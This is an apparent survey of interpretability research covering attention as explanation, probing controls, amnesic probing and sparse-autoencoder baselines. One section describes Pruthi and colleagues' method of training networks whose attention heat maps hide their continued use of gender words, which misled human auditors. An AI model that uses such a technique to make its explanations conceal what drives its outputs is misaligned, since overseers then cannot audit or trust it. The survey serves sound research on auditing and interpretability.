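"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether a task needs attention at all, by fixing all the attention weights to be equal and retraining the network. On diabetes records, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On one of the two news tasks, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The paper argues that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and drops both news tasks, on the grounds that shuffling weights the network doesn't need proves nothing about explanation.

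For its second test, "Attention is not not Explanation" retrained the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied little on short film-review excerpts but widely on records of patients without diabetes. The very different weights that the search in "Attention is not Explanation" had found for those records are therefore weaker evidence that attention doesn't explain predictions.

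In the third test, they gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a small network that sees each word without its neighbors. If the weights pick out useful words, the small network should benefit from them. The fourth test was a fairer version of the search. They trained a whole new network to match the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's, by minimizing

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

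Here a is the new network and b the original. TVD measures the gap between their predictions, KL measures the gap between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the second gap counts. They then gave the new network's weights to the small network as well, with these F1 scores:

| Weights used by the small network | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review excerpts | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
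| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary BiLSTM's weights carry information about which words matter for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that attention is not arbitrary and that the alternative weights are not equally good explanations.

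But the table doesn't show that the BiLSTM itself relied on those words, and the fourth test gives some reason to doubt it. On full film reviews, the network trained to differ scored 0.905, as high as the original, even though its attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615. The small network did worse with these weights than with equal weights. So a BiLSTM can classify reviews well while its attention points away from the useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that their results partly support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though they thought the original search had greatly exaggerated it.

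### Does an alternative refute an explanation?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected, without relying on any experiment, that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity." Attention offers one explanation of a prediction, and a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. If a review contains both "superb" and "dazzling", either word may be enough for the network to classify it as positive. If the attention falls on "superb", the fact that "dazzling" would also have been enough doesn't make "superb" irrelevant.

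Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection. They replied that when there are several good reasons for a prediction, the network should highlight all of them, but they accepted that others might be satisfied with one sufficient reason.

The objection works well for two words of praise, but less well for "waste" and "was", because "was" is not a second good reason to call a film bad. The prediction stayed the same because the position of "was" already held information about the rest of the review. The network did put most of its weight on the position of "waste", but the unchanged prediction refutes the inference people usually draw from the heat map, that the network would have answered differently had it put the weight elsewhere.

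### Networks trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided the complaint about artificial weights by training networks that produce misleading weights themselves. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

−λ log(1 − A)

where A is the share of attention on the forbidden words. With half of the attention on those words the penalty is 0.69λ, and with a thousandth of it the penalty is almost zero. Nothing in the objective stops the network from using the words.

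One task was to tell physicians from surgeons using short biographies. The researchers had arranged the data so that gender helped predict the profession, and they made gender words such as "she" and "Mr." the forbidden words. An ordinary BiLSTM put 50% of its attention on these words and classified 96.4% of the biographies correctly. With the penalty for attending to them, that attention fell to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A BiLSTM that never saw the gender words was right on 93.3%, so the penalized network was evidently still using them.

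The result also held for BERT, a transformer with several heads (separate sets of attention weights that work in parallel) in each layer. The largest share of attention that any final-layer head gave to the gender words fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, and accuracy went from 97.2% to 97.1%. But in a sentiment task where attention to the whole film review was forbidden and only an irrelevant sentence was allowed, the BiLSTM's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's barely changed.

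Pruthi and colleagues also found out how the models used words that received little attention. In a gender-identification task, they set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training. The BiLSTM was still right more than 99% of the time, because it had already passed the information to neighboring positions. A simpler network with no such connections fell to about 50%. It had made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that they still had an effect when multiplied by tiny weights.

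Then they showed heat maps from the BiLSTMs to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated heat maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

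This result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to audit a company's model by looking at its attention. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which aren't trained to hide anything. Pruthi and colleagues conclude only that, even if normal attention weights are informative, a reader would have to know how the network was trained before trusting them.

### What counts as an explanation?

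By the end of 2019 the two sides agreed on most of the facts, and the argument shifted to what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers call any plausible account of a decision an explanation, even if it is inaccurate. Under that definition, the existence of alternative attention weights is no objection, and researchers should test attention by asking people. Neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter had done this. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the alternative weights should concern researchers under the stricter definition, which requires an explanation to be faithful.

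Attention can still be called an explanation if explanations only have to be plausible, but that standard gives up most of what people wanted from attention. The manipulated heat maps deceived the students in the gender study because the students found them plausible. Even unmanipulated attention is not always plausible. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) found that on several datasets, networks put a good deal of their attention on punctuation.

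A philosophical paper by Grimsley and colleagues (2020) went further and argued that attention can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can change the attention in a network while holding everything else fixed. This seems too strong, since Serrano and Smith did change the weights and rerun the rest of the network. However, a network may behave oddly with weights it would never produce.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why researchers were trying to defend attention as an explanation. They observed that researchers in most of these papers wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and had in mind a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose. They follow the whole calculation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step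 in the middle. Attention is also little more convenient, since computing a gradient takes about one line of code. Researchers were even evaluating attention by how well it matched gradients, so they could have used the gradients directly.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that saliency methods have known failures and did not endorse any particular one. Their argument establishes that attention is the wrong tool for measuring word importance, but not that saliency methods measure it correctly.

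*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five explanation methods with one another and with attention, on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. On the BiLSTM, the average τ was 0.43 among the other methods and 0.18 between them and attention, much as Jain and Wallace would have predicted. On DistilBERT, the other methods averaged only 0.11 among themselves, less than the 0.17 between them and attention. This undermines the correlation test, the one piece of evidence that both sides had accepted in 2019, because a test that rejects attention for disagreeing with other methods would have to reject those methods too.

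### A model simple enough to solve

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the debate and tabulated 28 works. They found that researchers in different areas rarely cited one another and had used different tasks and networks, which made the results hard to combine. In reply to Bastings and Filippova, they argued that networks learn attention anyway to improve their performance, so it would be useful if it also served as an explanation, and that the debate had already led to attempts to make it do so. Some of these attempts changed the training to tie each vector more closely to its own word, and others trained the weights to match words that people had marked as important. They recommended the second approach when plausibility matters, and left open how to measure faithfulness.

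Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, complained that both sides had relied on experiments and lacked a theoretical foundation. They analyzed a transformer with a single layer, small enough to write out in full. With one attention head, its output is

f = Σₜ αₜ (w · vₜ)

where vₜ is the "value" vector that the network computes for the word at position t, and w is the final layer. Each word thus contributes its attention weight multiplied by w · vₜ, and a heat map of attention shows only the weight. A word with a weight of 0.6 contributes nothing if w · vₜ is zero. A word with a weight of 0.2 contributes −1 if w · vₜ is −5, and the heat map cannot show that it counted against the answer.

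The gradient for a word's input vector eₜ includes the missing parts:

∂f/∂eₜ = αₜ [ Wᵥᵀw + (w · (vₜ − v̄)/√d) Wₖᵀq ]

The left-hand term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the word contributes while its attention stays fixed. The right-hand term is the effect of changing how much attention the word receives, which depends on how far its value vector differs from the weighted average v̄. Wᵥ and Wₖ are the tables of learned numbers that produce values and keys, q is the query, and d is the length of the key vectors. The attention weight multiplies both terms, so attention and gradients are often correlated. They can still disagree because the part in brackets also varies from word to word.

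Lopardo and colleagues derived a similar formula for LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. Roughly, LIME measures a word's contribution minus that of the blank that replaces it. In their sentiment analysis example, only attention ranked "popular" as the most important word. They concluded that gradients and LIME capture more than attention does. This conclusion is hard to dispute for this network, but they warn that it may not apply directly to deeper ones.

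### From small classifiers to transformers

Most of the evidence comes from small recurrent classifiers. Bibal and colleagues' table names a network for 22 works, and only nine of those include a transformer. Findings about BiLSTMs that classify film reviews may not apply to the models people use now.

Transformers depend on attention much more than BiLSTMs do, which in one respect strengthens the case for using their attention weights as explanations. When Neely and colleagues made all the weights equal, the BiLSTM's accuracy at judging how two sentences relate fell from 66.7% to 65.9%, whereas DistilBERT's fell from 77.9% to 59.9%. Tasks that compare two texts also seem to need attention more than tasks with a single text. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that altering the learned weights substantially hurts performance in translation and in judging sentence pairs, but not in classifying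 single texts. They argued that in single-text tasks attention works more like a gate. However, evidence that a network needs its attention does not establish that the largest weights mark the words responsible for an answer.

Mixing is at least as much of a problem in transformers, where it happens again at every layer. A common remedy, attention rollout, averages each layer's table of weights with a table that keeps every position as it is, and multiplies the results together:

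Ã = ∏ₗ (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I)/2

Attention rollout traces attention back to the input words but still leaves out the values and the later calculations that Lopardo and colleagues showed to matter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists rollout as a standard method for transformers, alongside a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and treats raw attention maps as insufficient.

Attention has withstood criticism better as a description of what parts of a transformer do in general than as an explanation of individual predictions. Bibal and colleagues cite studies of BERT and GPT-2 in which particular heads consistently link verbs to their objects, or pronouns to the nouns they refer to. Such a pattern can hold across thousands of sentences without explaining why the model gave a particular answer.

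*Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, said the debate was unlikely to end soon, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. But in my reading, the evidence above settles a narrower point for the networks that researchers tested: a large attention weight on a word is not enough to show that the word caused the prediction.

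Whether attention is useful evidence at all depends on the network, the task and what else a researcher does with the weights.

Recent work mostly uses attention to suggest hypotheses, then tests them by intervening. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the field's move from visualizing attention to running experiments that alter individual heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* applies the same approach to text-generating models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 3.2. Its experiments redirect 16–24% of the attention and check whether the model's behavior changes in the direction predicted from the weights.

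## What did control experiments show about probing?

A probe is a separate classifier, unlike attention weights, which are part of the model they are supposed to explain. Its success is therefore less direct evidence that the model "knows" parts of speech. According to *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's 2021 review of the method, researchers have taken high accuracy to mean that the representations are good, that the information is easy to extract, or even that it explains how the model does its job, often without defining these terms.

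Critics of these inferences objected that the probe may have learned the task from its own training labels, that a probe may do nearly as well on an untrained model, and that the trained model may never use the information the probe finds.

### Probing untrained networks

Untrained networks were surprisingly hard to beat on probing tasks. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) reported that a BiLSTM with random weights already did very well. The network received ready-made word vectors, and multiplying them by random numbers at each step encoded some information about each word's position.

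*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained networks with an untrained one on part-of-speech tagging and on a harder task with more than a thousand tags for a word's role in the sentence. The untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on the first task and 8 on the second. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorizing combinations of neighboring words and their tags. When they gave the probes 1% of the training data, the untrained network fell below all the trained ones, and even below a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. Probes also identified neighboring words better from the untrained network than from any trained one. So training had taught the networks something about grammar, but a probe with plenty of data could score almost as well on an untrained network.

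How much this matters depends on the task. In *No Training Required* (2019), random encoders were competitive with trained ones on properties that mostly depend on individual words, such as tense, but trained encoders did better on others. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that random versions of two multilingual transformers beat guessing the most frequent label but did far worse than the trained models.

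### Giving every word a random label

An untrained network shows what a probe can achieve without the model's training, but not how much the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which won an award at the language-processing conference EMNLP, measured this with a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task and about as often as each tag occurs in real text. The word keeps that label wherever it appears. With invented labels, a control task might look like this:

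| | They | run | a | long | run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | verb | determiner | adjective | noun |
| Control tag | noun | adverb | verb | noun | adverb |

The model can't have learned that "run" is an adverb, because the researchers made up that label after the model was trained. A probe can only get it right by identifying the word and memorizing its label, so it has to guess for words that weren't in the probe's training data.

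Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested it on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two BiLSTM layers. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations, while a multilayer perceptron has one or more hidden layers in between and can learn more complicated rules. The results for the first layer of ELMo were:

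| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on meaningless ones. The larger probe can learn almost any labeling of words, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't help here. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did help, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, even the linear probe memorized a good deal.

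### Which layer of ELMo represents grammar better?

Several studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with linear probes and added an untrained BiLSTM:

| | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
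| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than the second but 5.4 points less selective. It is closer to the input, so a probe may be able to identify words more easily, and most words usually have one particular tag. The control also favored the second layer over the untrained network. Probes on the second layer had much less access to word identity, but the 1,000-unit probe was nearly as accurate as on the untrained network (97.0% against 97.1%), so they must have relied on something else that ELMo had learned. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

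Most of the second layer's advantage in selectivity comes from words being harder to identify there, so higher selectivity doesn't prove that the layer is better. The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the paper, likewise says the result "merely reopens the question."

Two later methods ranked the first layer above the second after all. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, counted the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, plus the bits needed to describe the probe. Using the first layer, a probe with two hidden layers predicted 97.5% of real tags and 91.9% of control tags correctly, but sending the real tags took 85 kilobits and sending the control tags took 470. Using the second layer, sending the real tags took 103 kilobits. Unlike accuracy, this measure gave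 stable results across ten probe designs.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, gave one probe the word's basic vector and another probe the same vector plus a layer's activations, then subtracted the first score from the second. This credits a layer only for what it adds to the word itself. For fine-grained part-of-speech tags, the first layer's lead shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.01. This confirmed the control experiment's finding that word identity inflated the first layer's lead, although the ranking did not change.

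### The case for the best possible probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the idea that a probe should be weak. If the aim is to find out how much information the activations R contain about the tags T, they argued, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a tag before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average error in bits is never lower than the remaining uncertainty, so the probe with the smallest error gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, Hewitt and Liang pose a "false dichotomy" when they ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

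Pimentel and colleagues also disliked the control task itself. It gives "love" one tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so a lookup table is the best solution. Choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing, and they asked why anyone should penalize memorizing when people memorize words to learn a language. Surely it matters whether the model or the probe did the memorizing, because the researcher wants to know what the model learned.

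Pimentel and colleagues pointed out an awkward consequence of their own mathematics. BERT almost certainly gives different activations for different sentences, so a perfect decoder could recover the sentence from them. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal facts only about English, not about BERT. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that mutual information must be the wrong goal. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the plain text, but only for a reader who can do unlimited work to decrypt it. Probing should instead measure how easily a simple function can use the information. Pimentel and colleagues had also recommended studying ease of extraction, so the two sides disagreed less than the phrase "false dichotomy" suggests.

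Pimentel and colleagues proposed replacing the activations with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for each word, instead of randomizing the labels. In English, the uncertainty about a part-of-speech tag was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits and fixed word vectors reduced it to 0.39, so BERT's use of context gained only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT showed no gain over the fixed vectors in six of the eleven languages they tested. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was at most about 12%. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later showed, in theory and in experiments, that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations are equivalent controls.

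### When two controls disagree

A more damaging result came from Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*. Cotterell had also worked on the 2020 objection. They did away with the separate classifier and had GPT-2 name the tag itself, after training a prefix of artificial tokens to put in front of the text. They compared this with ordinary probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

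| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Real tags, random GPT-2 (%) | Control tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 40.8 |

Prompting learns the least by itself when judged by the random model, since guessing the most common tag would already score 12.6%. But it is the least selective of the three methods when judged by the control task.

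Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. When they ran the control task on the random GPT-2, prompting's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%, and the other methods also dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model too. Hewitt and Liang's ELMo table already implied this, because the same linear probe scored 71.2% on one layer and 65.2% on the other. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation, so it can't be used to rank probes by how much they learn on their own.

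The random-model test is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest that a prefix may work by steering abilities the trained model already has, and that noise in a random model prevents this. If so, prompting's low score on a random model doesn't show that prompting would learn little in general.

### Removing what the probe found

Even a perfectly controlled probe shows only that information is available. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require. In synthetic tests, probes could predict such properties well above chance even when the properties appeared in the training data as random noise.

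In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's activations and measured whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Deleting any directions does damage, so they compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, because in this version of the test it could see the word it was predicting.

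| Property | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Words predicted after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did no harm. Removing coarse parts of speech did a lot of harm, and in a version of the test with the word hidden, the harm was mainly to grammatical words. Accuracy dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to rule one out, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough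 to refute the claim that a model must use whatever information a probe can read.

The figures for grammatical relations are less convincing, because the procedure deleted 738 directions and random deletion was almost as destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion, so the test could not show whether BERT used those properties. They then tried a more precise method that deletes one direction per label, running from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that label. Removing grammatical relations this way took 41 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while deleting 41 random directions lowered it only to 94.0%. BERT seems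 to use this information, but much of the original drop probably came from deleting other information along with it.

### Deleting one direction

Many researchers use a quicker version of the test, deleting only the single direction that the probe found:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is that direction, scaled to length one. If the model's performance drops, they conclude that it needed the information, and if it doesn't, that it didn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked whether the deletion removes the information at all by training a new probe afterward. The new probe recovered the original accuracy. In one network it went from 98.7% to 98.8%.

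For example, suppose a network stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second copy. If the network uses the first copy, its performance collapses even though y is still there. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change even though y may be essential. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs y.

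Jiang ran the experiments on small networks that tracked, for example, whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. On this task and one about permutations, deleting a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which would suggest that the networks hardly used the information. Deleting directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, suggested the opposite. It removed 78–98% of performance above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting equally many random directions removed at most 4%. However, many of these runs reached a limit of 100 directions before the probes fell to chance. In one run, the network still solved the task after linear probes could no longer read the information, so linear deletion can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

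### Why was there less of a fight?

Li and colleagues describe an "intense debate" over how to choose a probe, but nobody wrote the equivalent of *Attention is not not Explanation*. One likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang criticized how probes were used and also supplied a remedy. Researchers could keep their models and data, use the public code to train the same probe again on random labels, and report the difference. Jain and Wallace, by contrast, told people not to use attention heat maps and didn't offer a corrected way to read them.

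Probing researchers could also follow the advice without giving up much. A linear or 10-unit probe kept nearly all of the accuracy, and the control gave them a better argument that ELMo's second layer had learned something. Hewitt had designed probes himself and did not want to abolish them. Control tasks suit properties of single words, as Belinkov notes, so researchers who probed whole sentences could assume the problem did not apply to them.

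The critics agreed that probing needs a control but disagreed about which one was right. Pimentel and colleagues said they agreed with Hewitt and Liang about the need, and thanked Hewitt for suggestions. *Probing Across Time* (2021) cites both papers' concerns, adds baselines such as random vectors, and treats its scores as relative. Belinkov's review recommends controls for claims about what a probe can extract and interventions for claims about what a model uses.

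Better removal methods have spread more slowly. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 citations of the older method since 2024 in papers that mentioned neither of the two more precise alternatives.

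## Do sparse-autoencoder features beat random baselines?

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has already thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to remove this limit, because they train on activations without labels and researchers work out afterward what each feature represents. This also makes SAEs harder to check, since there are no labels to shuffle for a baseline. Critics have instead randomized the network under study or parts of the SAE itself.

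### How an SAE works and how researchers grade it

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, as long as few concepts are active at once. An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of strengths, and a function f sets most of them to zero:

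z = f(Wₑh + bₑ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the directions dⱼ:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Each feature has an encoder half, which determines when it fires and how strongly, and a decoder half, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts both halves together to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each feature.

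Researchers usually report explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. As evidence that individual features are meaningful, they add three further scores:

- In automatic labeling, one language model writes a feature's label, and a second, which sees only the label, predicts which new texts will make the feature fire. The score measures how often it is right.
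- In sparse probing, researchers pick the one or few features that differ most between, say, positive and negative reviews, and train a small classifier on those features alone.
- In causal editing, they change features and watch the output. In a test called RAVEL, they replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone.

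### Features from an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the weight-randomization test from the saliency debate to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained some SAEs on the trained models, and others on the models before training or on copies with new random weights. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

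They then labeled 100 features from each SAE. In many settings the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, and on the largest model the curves overlapped. The negative control stayed near chance. On the smallest models the random networks scored noticeably worse, which fits an earlier finding that labeling scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

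A random network still gives "small" much the same vector each time, and random weights need not destroy sparse structure. If h is a sum of a few directions, h = Dz, then multiplying by any table of weights W gives

Wh = (WD)z

which has the same few strengths and new directions. An SAE can therefore find real structure in a random network, but that structure comes from the text.

Features in the trained models did fire on a greater variety of words in later layers, whereas those in the random models mostly still fired on only one or a few. The labeling score does not capture this difference, because a feature that fires only on "small" is easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. They titled the first version of their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and later changed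 the title to fault the metrics.

### Competing with ordinary probes

If SAE features are the concepts a network uses, a classifier built from a few of them should need less data and be less affected by wrong labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly using Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, had helped build the SAEs it tested.

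For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the test score improved. With plenty of data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help on average when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one answer much rarer than the other. When up to half of the training labels were wrong, the probes had no advantage over logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

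Some features were narrower than their labels. One labelled "mentions of living rooms" separated English sentences that mention living rooms from those that don't with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the sentences were translated into French, the AUC was 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase.

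The researchers also found that a weak baseline could easily have misled them. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both kinds of probe read only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use every token. That figure dropped to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use every token too.

This is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept for which labels already exist, but weaker evidence about whether the features are real. The researchers point out that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a probe only slightly, and a method trained on labels has a natural advantage in predicting them. SAEs might still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own negative results on practical tasks in March 2025.

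### When the true features are known

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. To favor the SAEs, they matched the settings to the data, with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time.

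When every direction was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. TopK found 99.9%, so the task was solvable and the data cannot explain the others' failure.

In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

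The percentages in this version are low partly because every direction counts equally toward the total, even though the most common could appear in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. With frequencies this uneven, the most common 8% of directions account for roughly 55% of all activity, so an SAE could learn only those and still explain much of the variance. The experiment shows that good reconstruction does not prove an SAE has found the right features. It is weaker evidence of how many features an SAE finds in a language model, where the concepts may not be independent random directions.

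### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. If the usual scores measure learned features, these crippled versions should do much worse. They made three of them:

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | All the directions dⱼ | When each feature fires and how strongly |
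| Frozen Encoder | The encoder weights Wₑ, which determine what excites each feature | The firing thresholds and all the directions |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point | The encoder, and the directions within that limit |

The abstract compares the baselines with fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score is the accuracy of predictions made from automatic labels, on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't. The probing and editing figures come from different baselines, as the fuller results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B show:

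| | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric. The Frozen Decoder came close on single-feature probing but fell well behind on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder did the opposite. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on editing and single-feature probing, and in all 30 on explained variance.

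Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may do most of their learning while staying close to their initial weights. In one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most feature directions had barely changed. They also argue that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match almost any given concept by chance, which would inflate probing scores.

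### How random are the baselines?

The baselines are less random than the paper's subtitle, *Do SAEs Beat Random Baselines?*, suggests, because each of them learns a good deal.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder has the most freedom. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r, and training may choose it. If u points at a concept the model uses, d has a cosine of 0.6 with that concept. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The "nearly random" direction can therefore be almost 30 times better aligned with a concept than chance would make it.

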